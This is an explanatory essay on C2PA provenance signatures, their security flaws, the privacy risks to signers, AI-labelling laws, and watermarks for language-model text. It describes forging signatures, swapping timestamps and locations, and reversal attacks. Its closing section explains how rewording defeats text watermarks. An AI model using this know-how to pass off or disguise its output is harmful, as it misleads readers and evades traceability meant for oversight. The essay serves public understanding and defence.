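The C2PA began a conformance programme in 2025 to decide which products to trust. It certifies programs that write records, tools that check them and companies that issue certificates, and it publishes a list of each. It also assigns security ratings called assurance levels. Google reports that the Pixel's camera app reached Level 2, the highest so far.

Nikon released signing for its Z6 III on 27 August 2025, in a service aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. Eight days later it confirmed a fault that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered. The camera's multiple exposure mode, which merges several shots into one, could lead the Z6 III to sign a picture from a camera without the signing feature.

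Over the following weeks, Horshack got the camera to sign an AI image of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed picture was an exact copy of the AI original, and it passed the checks. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that he did not photograph a screen.

Nikon suspended the service and told users in September that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Photographers who had done nothing wrong lost their proof along with Horshack, because the company could not tell genuine signatures from forged ones. Even after the suspension, cameras that already held certificates could keep signing as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's online service.

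Cancelling a certificate, called *revocation*, helps only if verification tools check for it. The C2PA's software included code for this, but the available tools did not run it by default. When Horshack forced a check, his forgeries failed as they should have. He asked the developers to change the default, and said he thought Nikon had done everything it could. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation to November 2025 and reports that, months later, Adobe's checking tool still showed the signature on his AI picture as valid. Another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

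Nikon could at least stop issuing certificates, but a highly rated phone may be no safer. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) includes an AI image that a checking tool accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's camera app.

### Five goals and how they fail

Golaszewski and colleagues investigated whether such failures were accidents or came from the standard. The team included researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the forensics company Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency. They examined the specifications, several checking tools and the conformance programme. They also made a mathematical model of the messages that cameras, timestamping services and checking tools exchange, and analysed what an attacker could do to those messages.

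The C2PA specifications contain two security promises. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a trustworthy system needs three more, and conclude that the C2PA currently achieves none of the five.

| Goal | Source of the goal | What it requires | Weakness, besides unchecked revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | C2PA | Tools detect tampering with the record | None needed |
| Weak file integrity | C2PA | Tools detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers | None needed |
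| Timestamp agreement | The researchers | The signing device and the checking tool agree on the time | Attackers can replace timestamps |
| Validator consistency | The researchers | Approved tools with the same rules and trust lists give the same answer | Loose rules and missing version numbers |
| Strong file integrity | The researchers | Tools detect a change to any part of the file | The hash can skip some parts |

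**Revocation.** An attacker who obtains a signing key can sign any statement about any file, so every goal in the table fails if tools don't check whether a certificate has been revoked. The C2PA made this check optional to protect privacy. The only method it allows is for a tool to ask the issuer online about a specific certificate. Each Pixel 10 photograph has its own certificate, so the request could reveal to the issuer which picture someone is viewing.

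Golaszewski and colleagues accept the concern but think the C2PA chose the wrong remedy. An issuer could publish a list of all cancelled certificates, which a tool could download and search privately, but the specifications forbid this. Such lists may be less convenient for phones that use a new certificate for every picture, since cancelling one phone's certificates could add thousands of entries. Still, a long list is easier to deal with than a forgery that passes the check.

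**Timestamps.** The outside service signs the camera's signature, but the camera's signature doesn't cover the timestamp. Someone can therefore replace the timestamp without invalidating the camera's signature. An honest service always stamps the present time, so the simplest way to exploit this is to make an old picture look new. For example, a photograph of last year's flood could appear to be from this morning. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the date on a test picture, and the checking tool displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. They propose including evidence of the time in the data that the camera signs.

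**Location.** The standard lets a device leave some bytes out of the hash, in a gap called the *exclusion range*, so that people can later delete sensitive details without invalidating the signature. The Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS location there, which would help the woman at the protest post a picture without revealing where she stood. But the gap also lets a stranger write in a false location, such as another city, and the signature stays valid. Golaszewski and colleagues did this with a Pixel photograph, and an approved tool called Proofmode Verify displayed the false location without detecting the change. They suggest using additional signatures so that people can still remove private details without leaving the field open for anyone to change.

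Some signed files stop validating over time. A picture from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State, who oversees the state's elections, validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues blame such failures partly on expired certificates. They note that American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months and lenders to keep certain records for 25 months. Someone who checks the Arizona picture today could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had been tampered with.

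The conformance programme does not catch these problems. Golaszewski and colleagues report that it certifies products without technical review, relying largely on what companies say about their own products. It doesn't examine source code and sets no security requirements for checking tools. Microsoft's researchers describe the same programme as a foundation for high-confidence checking. It could become one, since a public list of approved products is a necessary start, but at present a place on the list is weak evidence that a product is secure.

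Google and the coalition adopted some of the proposed fixes in the Pixel 10 Pro and in version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026. Golaszewski and colleagues don't itemise these fixes in their policy summary, and they write that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns. They still list the revocation, timestamp and location attacks as problems.

They conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. That seems too strong for journalism if it means ignoring the records altogether. A picture editor who also phones the photographer and compares the scene with a map loses little if the signature is forged. The warning fully applies to ordinary readers, who see an icon in a feed and have no other evidence, and to any automatic system that treats a valid signature as conclusive.

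### Microsoft's case for combining methods

Microsoft, a founder of the C2PA, published the most candid account of the weaknesses from inside the coalition. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, dated January 2026, predates the April analysis but covers much of the same ground. It concedes that no foolproof method exists, and argues that signed records become much more dependable when combined with an *invisible watermark*, a faint pattern in the picture or sound that software can detect. A watermark usually survives a screenshot or a site that strips the manifest, because it is part of the image. It can hold an identification number that leads to a copy of the manifest in a database.

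Microsoft's researchers also considered *fingerprints*, which are hashes designed to stay nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. A company can store the fingerprints of files it has signed and look for near matches later. But two different pictures can share a fingerprint, so the researchers would reserve this method for investigators who can inspect each match by eye.

To see how the three methods work together, they listed the results a checking tool could get. A manifest can match the file, fail to match it or be absent. A watermark check has five possible outcomes, and so does a fingerprint check. Of the 75 combinations, they treated 60 as possible. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in these either the file contained a valid manifest with a matching hash, or the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file exactly.

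The 60 combinations are not equally likely, so 20 out of 60 doesn't mean that a third of pictures would pass. An exact match is also hard to get, because a site that strips the manifest usually compresses the picture too, which changes the hash. The watermark would still lead to the right record, but the tool could no longer rule out a small, important edit, and the result would fall to low confidence. Microsoft's researchers recommend showing the public only high-confidence results. Under that rule, many genuine pictures on social media would show no result, even with both methods working.

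They have good reason for caution, because attackers can use accurate labels to discredit genuine pictures. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to retouch a patch of sky in a real photograph of police violence, then shares the result. The tool accurately records that it edited the picture. If a website shows only "AI-generated or modified", the photograph looks fake, and the officer's defenders can cite an official-looking label. Microsoft calls this a *reversal attack* and proposes showing viewers which part of the picture changed, next to a small copy of the original, so they can judge whether the change matters.

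Reversal can also make an AI image pass as a camera photograph, when someone strips the image's marks and signs it with a stolen certificate. Microsoft's researchers expect a good checking tool to catch this if somebody has reported the theft. Their argument depends heavily on tools rejecting cancelled certificates, and at least one approved tool still accepted Nikon's after the company had publicly cancelled them.

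How far a signature can be trusted also depends on the device that makes it. Microsoft's researchers say that high confidence isn't feasible when an ordinary offline camera adds the record, because its owner may be able to tamper with it. They trust data centres most, then phones with secure chips, and personal computers least, because the owner of a computer can replace any program on it. Microsoft sells cloud computing and so has an interest in this ranking, but the technical reasons for it are sound. The researchers recommend secure hardware for cameras and, since version 2.3, certificates that show how secure the signing device was.

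The ranking is a problem for people filming in dangerous places, who often have no internet connection and own cheaper devices. Microsoft's researchers acknowledge that such people need secure local signing, and that connecting to an online service may be impossible or unwise. Google designed the Pixel's system to work offline, which helps people who can afford the phone.

### When the record and the watermark disagree

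Combining methods can also produce contradictions. Nemecek and colleagues made 500 AI images, added an invisible watermark from Meta to each, and signed copies with either an accurate or a misleading record. The accurate record named the AI model. The misleading one stated only that a photo editor had edited the picture, and was still valid because the standard doesn't require signers to fill in the field for the type of source, which it left out. Anyone who checked that record would see an edited photograph, even though the watermark identified the image as AI-made.

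The watermark held 256 bits, and the researchers counted it as present if software recovered at least 192 of them (75 percent). If an unmarked picture behaves like a series of coin tosses, it should match about 128 bits by luck, with a standard deviation of 8. A match of 192 bits is eight standard deviations above that average, so false alarms should be extremely rare. The watermark stayed detectable after compression, cropping and a simulated screenshot. When the researchers' software read the record and the watermark together, it classified all 3,500 test images correctly.

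Detecting the watermark was easier in Nemecek and colleagues' test than it would be in practice, because they knew which one to look for. A public tool would have to recognise marks from many companies, some of which keep their detectors private. Microsoft's researchers warn that if a detector is open to everyone, attackers can query it repeatedly to work out how to remove or copy the mark. But the test's forgery was also harder to pass off, because Nemecek and colleagues signed it with a certificate they had made themselves, and a tool that enforces the trust list would have flagged an unknown signer. To avoid this, a real forger would need an approved program that doesn't record where a picture came from.

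Microsoft's own procedure would miss this contradiction because it stops once it finds a valid manifest with a matching hash, without looking for a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues knew of no checking system in use that compared the manifest with the watermark. Adding the comparison should take little extra work wherever a company already runs both checks, and it would give an editor a clear reason to question a file.

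For files with no record or watermark, the remaining option is software that guesses from the picture itself whether AI made it. Microsoft's researchers put the accuracy of their own detectors at roughly 95 percent on undisguised output from known generators. Research they cite found that the precision of off-the-shelf detectors fell below 70 percent on difficult tests. The researchers also worry that a better detector does more damage when it fails, because people will have learned to trust it.

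That is one reason they expect attention to shift from marking AI output to certifying genuine recordings. They foresee the distrust of unsigned media that WITNESS warned about in 2019. To remedy this, they suggest that checking tools start alerting viewers when the tools cannot establish a file's origin, and that investigators consider other evidence when a witness to an atrocity had no signing tool.

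## Who a Content Credential can identify

A witness who does own a signing tool runs a different risk, because the record that supports her footage may also be traced to her. The C2PA has tried to reduce this risk by taking people out of the core of its standard. Its security guidance for version 1.4 based trust on the identity of the "actor" behind the signing key, who could be a person. In version 2.0, the C2PA based trust on the identity of the claim generator, the camera or program that writes the record. According to the C2PA's *FAQs*, the core standard leaves out individuals and organisations to protect privacy, and some groups of users are writing extensions that add them back.

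An extension can therefore still add a name to a file. If a file carries no name, the rest of the record can narrow down who made it.

### A second signature, for a person

Every record needs a certificate, and the C2PA requires the X.509 format that secure websites use. The company that issues a certificate can always recognise it later, so it can identify the customer even if the certificate mentions only a camera app, provided it kept a note of who asked for it.

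The main identity extension comes from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), part of the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body. A file that uses it carries two kinds of signature. According to Creator Assertions, the maker of the camera or software vouches for the first. A person or organisation makes the second with their own key.

In the notation of the flooded street example, the photographer's software lists the hashes of the assertions she wants to stand behind, *p = (H(a₁), …, H(aₙ))*, and signs the list with her key, giving *t = Sign(p)*. The list, the signature and her credential form a new assertion, *aₙ₊₁*. The camera or editing program adds *H(aₙ₊₁)* to the claim and signs the claim as usual. Nobody can move her name to a different picture, because *a₁* holds the hash of this one. Creator Assertions tells readers to treat her signature as a sign that she authorised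 the work or took part in it.

The identity in a Content Credential need not come from a passport. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Building AI Trust at Scale* mentions social media accounts and ISNI numbers, which identify musicians and other creators, and anticipates other kinds of digital credentials. It also calls for "archival-quality identity", because people may discover a song or film decades after its release. That suits a composer whose heirs collect royalties, but it would also keep the name of someone who filmed a crime attached to the footage for as long as the file exists.

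Supporters of the extension have a reasonable case. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap*, from the group that Adobe founded to promote the standard, argues that audiences need to know whether a post came from the person or organisation claiming it. A signature can confirm this for a politician or a broadcaster, who wants to be identified anyway.

News publishers have the clearest use for identifying themselves in a Content Credential. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, advises them to sign with an approved tool and add their identity through CAWG. It also keeps a list of verified news publishers that checking tools can consult. A certificate costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, according to IPTC (2026).

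This arrangement lets a reporter stay anonymous under her employer's name, as long as the newsroom removes everything else that could identify her. Taddist (2025) warns in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* that careless newsroom practice can expose the identity, location or equipment of journalists in the field.

The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, published in September 2025, examines how far such links could extend. Between October 2023 and June 2025, researchers at the American non-profit read the specifications, followed developers' public discussions and interviewed people who had worked on the standard. They concluded that the C2PA had left identity out of its core specification but that the system could still connect to commercial and government identity schemes. Companies can also create their own types of assertion, which others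 can adopt. The coalition bans explicit personal information only in the assertions it controls, so a company could presumably create a field for an employee number.

The review describes what the standard permits but does not measure how often companies collect such data. Kate Kaye, its main author, told Goldman (2025), in *Big Tech's standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line*, that many people take the system for a content label and overlook the "layers of identifiable information" it may contain.

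### Details that add up

A record can include the time, place, device and editing software. Any one of these usually fits many people, but together they may fit only one. WITNESS also warns about collections of files. A government could gather the records of an activist's published photographs over several months and map her movements, even if no single picture revealed anything sensitive.

Some file formats cannot hold a manifest, so companies can keep manifests in online databases called *manifest repositories*, according to C2PA's implementation guidance. These databases make manifests easier to collect.

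Genuine pictures can lose their records on social media, so Microsoft's researchers recommend a watermark that leads back to a stored record. The watermark works equally well on a picture whose owner removed the record on purpose. C2PA acknowledges in its harms assessment that a watermark may lead to an older, fuller version of the record, including details the owner had deleted. It advises companies that run repositories to let creators delete records or decide which ones the public can search. If a photographer's repository follows this advice and nobody breaks into it, she could keep a detailed record for her own catalogue and release a shorter one.

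Servers can also collect information before anyone publishes a file. A camera that requests a timestamp from an outside service reveals its internet address and the moment of signing. Checking a file can reveal similar information if the tool contacts a server to fetch a record or check whether a certificate is still valid. WITNESS points out that the specifications require neither consent nor disclosure when this happens. Suppose a whistleblower and her editor check a leaked picture the night before they publish it. Anyone who later obtained the server's log would find their two requests listed first.

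The coalition has reduced this exposure in ordinary viewing by preferring to store information inside the file and designing the system to avoid fetching data from elsewhere during normal playback. Checking for cancelled certificates is optional, partly because the coalition was concerned about logs. The Pixel 10 avoids part of the problem by keeping a secure clock and making its own timestamps, so no outside timestamping service receives a request. Lynch and Hanna explain that Google designed this for photographers without a signal.

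### The filmmaker's default settings

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in Geneva on 8 July 2026, illustrates these risks with seven fictional scenarios in which the system exposes or harms somebody. In one, a government passes a law against disinformation and uses the records it requires to find a reporter. In another, a local newsroom hides its part in an investigation behind a foreign partner, but the records reveal it. In Marks & Clerk's *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights*, an attendee at the launch describes another case, in which someone loses a role checking online content because the government dislikes their views.

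Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* reproduces the scenario of a documentary filmmaker at length. The scenario involves no hostile government. She uses an editing program that supports Content Credentials because her foreign distributors require it. When she installed the program, she entered her name, email address and country because it asked for them, as most programs do.

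By default, the program uses the CAWG extension to attach those account details to every file she exports. She could turn this off in an advanced settings panel, but she has never opened it, and it is written for people who know the C2PA specifications. For most of the year this does her no harm, because she wants credit for her films.

Then she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise. She decides to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but she exports it without checking the credentials panel, and the file includes her name. The group and anyone else who receives an unaltered copy can read her name.

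Hidden data in ordinary photographs has exposed people for years, but the signature makes the danger worse. Someone named in unsigned data can say that another person typed the name in, since anyone could have. The filmmaker would have to explain away a cryptographic record from a program she uses every day.

Nobody in the story attacks anything or breaks a rule of the file format. The program made one poor choice for her, and her distributors had chosen the program. The footage also involves no AI. Techdirt's editor, Mike Masnick, points this out because readers had dismissed his earlier worries about marking rules as relevant only to people who use AI.

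### One tool, few users

Leaving every name out of a Content Credential doesn't necessarily protect people. WITNESS describes an organisation that documents war crimes and takes great care to keep its staff safe. Staff in dangerous regions publish footage with no identity attached, while in safer regions the organisation signs its work openly because tribunals and monitoring bodies value the source. The same specialised tool writes both sets of records, so the records could link the anonymous footage to the organisation.

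An investigator learns from the organisation's public archive that it uses this tool. He then searches an index of published records and finds the tool's signature on the anonymous footage. Other evidence places the organisation in the area, so he concludes that it produced the footage, without having to break the cryptography or watch anyone.

Privacy researchers call the people who could have produced something an *anonymity set*. The larger the set, the more protection a missing name gives. Suppose 4,000 people use the tool worldwide and 20 of them work in the country where the footage appeared. If a fifth of those 20 were in the right province that month, only four people could have filmed it. If three of the four belong to one organisation and all four are equally likely to have filmed it, an investigator who blames that organisation has a three in four chance of being right. If the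 footage had instead come from a phone's standard camera app with 500,000 users in the country, and a fifth of them were in the province, 100,000 people could have filmed it.

A new certificate for each picture would hide which copy of the tool signed it, but the record would still show which tool it was.

Wider adoption should make people who sign sensitive footage harder to pick out than they are now, because more people would be signing. It would also make unsigned files look more suspicious. Castellanos and Santos, who both work for WITNESS, wrote in late November that most content still carries no provenance (*Do We Need a Right to Reality?*, 2026).

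### Opt-in, redaction and a list of harms

C2PA's defence rests partly on choice, since it describes its aim as global, opt-in adoption that respects privacy and human rights. The filmmaker opted in, but only to a program that her distributors demanded, and she never knowingly agreed to attach her name. The war crimes organisation opted in freely and with good reason, because an unsigned video might carry less weight with a tribunal.

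TikTok opts its users in to Content Credentials automatically, according to Goldman, while Meta and Adobe generally leave the decision to creators. People who don't use the credentials may be trusted less. IPTC expects audiences to grow suspicious of files without credentials and hopes that a missing credential will eventually be enough to suggest that a file may be untrustworthy.

Adrian Gropper made this objection in September 2021, on a web standards mailing list discussing the first public draft. He argued that the decision to post a photograph anonymously is almost never the poster's alone, because platforms set conditions and nobody can predict future dangers. He wrote that a system that "makes surveillance more efficient will be abused by the powerful". He could offer no evidence specific to the C2PA, since nobody had deployed it.

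The coalition also points to redaction, which lets people remove sensitive parts of a record and keep the rest. Redaction would have saved the filmmaker if she had known there was something to remove, but once she had sent the file, it could not change other people's copies. The World Privacy Forum notes that users can redact only some types of assertion, and quotes the coalition's warning that redacted information "may still be accessible". Redaction does little to help the war crimes organisation, because the revealing detail is the tool's signature, and the footage has no valid record without it.

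The coalition's best answer is that it foresaw most of these problems. In its harms assessment, C2PA (2024) anticipates laws that force journalists to register their identity, police searches by location, and the tracking of people who look up records. It also anticipates AI tools that require users to sign in and then put personal details into Content Credentials, much as happens to the filmmaker. It recommends that programs ask for consent and show creators a preview of the information before signing.

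A preview would have protected her. But previews are only recommended, and a company that omits them can still produce files that pass every cryptographic check. The World Privacy Forum says more generally that products can override the privacy guidance. The coalition could make its advice a condition of approval by refusing to certify any program that attaches a name by default.

The coalition has less power over governments. The harms assessment proposes lobbying for laws that avoid misuse and setting up ways to hold products to the coalition's principles. WITNESS observes that a state could require journalists to register before their work carries a verified record, without any change to the specifications. It thinks a more likely danger in the near term is that a well-meaning regulator will make the records compulsory without understanding what they can reveal.

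C2PA and WITNESS agree on most of the facts. C2PA drew on WITNESS's consultations when it modelled these harms, and WITNESS still supports provenance. At the Geneva launch described in WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, Jacobo Castellanos called for technology that "does two things at once", authenticating content and protecting the people who make it. WITNESS argues that technical standards cannot do this without rules and accountability around them. Its scenarios are invented, so they show that these harms are possible under the present standard, but not how common they will be.

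### Four ways to sign privately

Better cryptography could reduce the dependence on good behaviour. Paquin's *Privacy for C2PA signers* compares four methods of protecting signers' privacy and includes working prototypes of two. In one example, a photographer wants to prove that she works for a news agency without revealing, even to the agency, which of its photographers took a picture. If the agency didn't know, a court or government couldn't force it to identify her.

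| Method | Can people who check files link the signer's work? | Can the issuer recognise the signer? | Does the present standard support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-made certificate | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| One-use certificate | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signature | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof over an ordinary certificate | No | No | In part |

A signer can make her own certificate without a company vouching for it. No issuer can then identify her, but people can see that the same key signed all her files. Paquin suggests this for an artist like Banksy, who wants people to recognise his work without learning his name. He could publish the certificate on his website so that people can compare it with the one in a picture. The certificate can't prove that the signer works for a news agency or that a real camera took the picture.

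With one-use certificates, the signer gets a new certificate for each file, as on the Pixel 10, so viewers can't connect two pictures through their keys. The issuer can still recognise each certificate as one it issued. Google promises not to log internet addresses, but Paquin's classification doesn't factor in that promise, and someone hiding from a government that can give the issuer orders should not rely on it.

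A news agency could issue one-use certificates to its photographers to prove that they belong to the agency. As the issuer, the agency could identify a photographer if a court demanded it. Paquin writes in an earlier draft that this would be hard to run because every signing device would have to manage a constant supply of keys.

**BBS signatures** are named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham. The agency signs a credential that lists several facts about the photographer, perhaps her name, employer and region. When she signs a picture, her software uses the credential to produce a new proof that is tied to that picture and reveals only the facts she chooses. Revealing some facts while hiding the rest is called *selective disclosure*.

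When someone at the agency signs a picture, their software scrambles the agency's signature on their credential with a new random number and puts the scrambled version in the proof. Anyone can still check it against the agency's public key, so viewers learn that someone at the agency signed the picture. Because the number changes each time, two proofs from the same credential look unrelated, and the agency can't match either to the credential it issued.

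The C2PA would have to change its standard to allow this. It could define a version of the X.509 certificate that works with BBS, or accept other kinds of credential for signing the claim. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is still standardising BBS.

Adding a private credential through the CAWG extension would not be enough to protect the signer's privacy. Paquin points out in his earlier draft, *C2PA Signer Privacy*, that the tool must still sign the whole record, including the identity assertion, with an ordinary certificate. Anyone who can trace that certificate to the signer does not need to break the credential's cryptography.

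Zero-knowledge proofs can work with ordinary certificates. The camera signs the picture in the usual way, and software then replaces the identifying parts of the record with a proof that the picture hasn't changed and that a valid certificate from a trusted issuer signed it. The proof hides the certificate's serial number and public key, so the issuer can't recognise the certificate.

The proof can name the issuer, or show only that the issuer belongs to a trusted group. The second option helps people whose issuer has few customers, because naming it would again narrow down who they could be. Paquin considers the method very promising because issuers and cameras could keep working as they do now. The first signature complies fully with the standard, but the anonymised record doesn't, because it uses a non-standard algorithm and a custom assertion that existing checking tools can't read without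 changes.

The Nikon affair illustrates a problem with hiding the serial number. A checking tool rejects a stolen certificate by finding its number among the cancelled ones, and it cannot look up a hidden number. The proof could also show that the hidden number is not on a published list of cancellations, but the C2PA would have to accept such lists, and Golaszewski and colleagues report that it forbids them.

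All four methods affect only the signer's key and certificate. A location field would still show the location, and the filmmaker's name would still be in her clip if the program had written it there. The photographer at the agency would need private signing, a program that adds nothing without asking, and a tool that enough other people use. Paquin wants developers to test these choices now, while the standard is still easy to change.

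## Laws that require AI-made media to be marked

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, China's labelling measures and India's 2026 rules on synthetic media now test WITNESS's worry about compulsory records. Lawmakers wrote all four in response to AI-made media, so they are stronger evidence than Content Credentials that distrust of AI can make verification compulsory. However, the rules verify where a file came from, and they mostly bind companies.

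Lawyers at DLA Piper (2026) distinguish *marking* from *labelling*. A mark is a signal for machines, such as signed metadata or an invisible watermark, while a label is a visible notice telling people that AI made the content. A mark can carry much more information than a label, and the person who posts the file may never see the mark.

### Who must mark what

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop generative AI systems to mark images, video, sound and text so that machines can detect them as AI-made. Organisations that use those systems professionally must label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to DLA Piper, a picture that plainly defies physics also needs no label, because the test is whether a reasonable viewer might mistake it for something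 real.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out methods of marking, which the Act doesn't prescribe. Signatories attach signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and may also log or fingerprint the output. IPTC concludes that only C2PA currently fits the code's description of signed metadata, so the EU has created demand for the standard without naming it. Signatories must also forbid their users from deliberately removing marks, and offer the public a free way to detect them.

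The *California AI Transparency Act* covers companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. It requires a hidden mark that gives, directly or through a link, the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Companies must also let users add a visible label. The law does not cover text, as the Washington think tank CEPA points out.

In October 2025 California extended its AI Transparency Act beyond AI companies. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data in the files they distribute. Sites that host other people's AI systems may not knowingly offer one that leaves out the required marks, according to LexBlog. From January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must offer a hidden mark that identifies the device and, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*,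 is on by default.

The duty on device makers comes closest to fulfilling the prediction that societies will demand proof of every file's origin, because it covers genuine photographs. But owners can switch the mark off, and older phones are exempt.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content require both visible labels and hidden marks. An AI service records in a file's metadata that the content is synthetic, along with the service's name or code and a content number. When a user uploads a file, the platform checks for this record and, if it finds one, tells viewers that AI made the file. If the record is missing but the user declares the file synthetic, the platform tells viewers that AI may have made it. If the platform only detects traces of AI, it tells viewers that it suspects AI made the file. The platform then adds its own name or code and a number to the metadata,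 which gives the file a second traceable entry.

India's rules apply to *intermediaries*, a legal term for services that store or pass on other people's information, when they help people make or share synthetic media. Visual content needs a prominent label, and sound needs a spoken notice at the start. Both need permanent metadata with a unique identifier, where technically feasible. The identifier must lead to the "computer resource" that made or changed the content, according to Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site. Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, explains that this phrase refers to the intermediary's system, not a user's own laptop. The largest platforms must also ask users to declare synthetic media and verify these declarations, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2026).

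| Rules | Who must act | What they must add | In force | Penalty | What the mark identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers; organisations that publish deepfakes or some AI text | Machine-readable mark on all media, including text; visible label on deepfakes and some text | 2 August 2026; older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add marks | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) | AI origin, and in practice the company; no account or person |
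| California, AI Transparency Act | AI providers with over 1 million monthly users; model-hosting sites; platforms with over 2 million monthly users; device makers | Hidden mark with company, system, version, time and unique identifier; optional visible label; no text | Providers 2 August 2026; platforms and hosting sites 1 January 2027; new devices 1 January 2028 | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately for AI providers | Company and tool, or camera model; an account only if the company keeps matching logs |
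| China, labelling measures | AI services, platforms, and users who publish AI content | Visible or audible label; metadata with provider's name or code and a content number | 1 September 2025 | No separate fine; regulators apply existing laws | Company and item; account and person through the company's records |
| India, 2026 amendment to the IT Rules | Services that help make or share synthetic media | Visible label or spoken notice; permanent metadata with a unique identifier | 20 February 2026 | Loss of legal protection for what users post | The service's system; an account through the company's records |

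The penalties differ widely. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face an EU fine of €300 million, while an AI provider that broke one Californian requirement every day for a year would owe about $1.8 million. India's rules may worry platforms more than either fine, because they could become liable for their users' posts.

### Early compliance

Before the EU and Californian rules applied, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators. Only 8 percent labelled deepfakes adequately, an even smaller share than had adequate watermarks.

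After both laws took effect on 2 August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, worked with WITNESS to test thirteen large AI providers. Seven had no dedicated public detection tool. Among those that did, only one company's tool recognised every image from its own generator. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier audit, which looked for marks, not detectors, but they suggest that many companies were late to comply.

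A detector that misses images made by its own company's AI is a particular problem, because people will probably take "no mark found" to mean that an image is real. Participants in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues seemed to interpret missing labels the same way.

At the time of the test, 82 organisations had signed the marking section of the code. On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Midjourney or xAI, which makes Grok. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

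Even with full compliance, most people would need software to read the marks. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) gives the example of a friend who receives a properly marked picture in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark. To check the picture, someone has to guess which company's tool to open. Signatories to the code have until 2 February 2027 to remove this guesswork, either by routing queries between detectors or by adding a public sign that shows which detector to use.

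### A watermark in ordinary prose

Text is harder to mark than a picture because it has no pixels to hide a pattern in. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI, proposed hiding a mark in that random choice.

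Aaronson's scheme uses a secret key and the preceding few words to compute a number *rᵢ* between 0 and 1 for each candidate next word *i*. The program then chooses the candidate with the largest *rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)*, where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave that candidate.

Suppose the model is finishing the phrase "the weather was cold and" and gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. If the key produces 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "grey", the two words' values are about 0.31 and 0.57, so the program writes "grey". Over many different contexts, "overcast" is still chosen 60 percent of the time, as it would be without a watermark.

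Someone with the key can recompute *r* for every word in a passage and add up *ln(1/(1 − r))*. Ordinary text averages 1 per word. Marked text averages more, because words with a high *r* are more likely to be chosen. The average is 1.5 where the model gave two words equal probability. Where only one word fits, as after "2 + 2 =", the average stays at 1 and the mark can't be detected.

Long passages are easier to identify because the extra score grows in proportion to length, while random variation grows only with the square root of length. Editing can change a much larger share of the numbers than of the words. If each number depends on a word and the four before it, changing a quarter of the words at random leaves only 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent, of the numbers intact.

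Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). OpenAI built its own watermark, textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 percent of 400-token ones, with a target of one false alarm per hundred unmarked passages. Detection fell to 17 percent after someone changed a quarter of the words. It was also much worse on mathematical text, which allows less choice of words.

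*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts. She was replying to some critics who maintain that influencing word choice must make writing worse, and she said the drafters had discussed a threshold of 200 tokens with the main providers. The mathematics supports her claim, since each word keeps its original probability. Google also served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings.

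Objections about scope are more serious. The Act exempts AI that only helps with standard editing, but Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's mark can attach to proofread text, while a wholly AI-written article can appear without a label. Anthropic replies that only words Claude chose carry the mark, so a few corrections may be too few to detect. But a translation carries the full mark even if a person wrote the original, and the detector can't show whether Claude translated the text or wrote it.

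GeekWire objects that users didn't opt in, can't see the mark and can't turn it off. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region, so a European law now affects emails written in Canada. A narrower rollout was possible. OpenAI announced marks by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and lets developers elsewhere choose.

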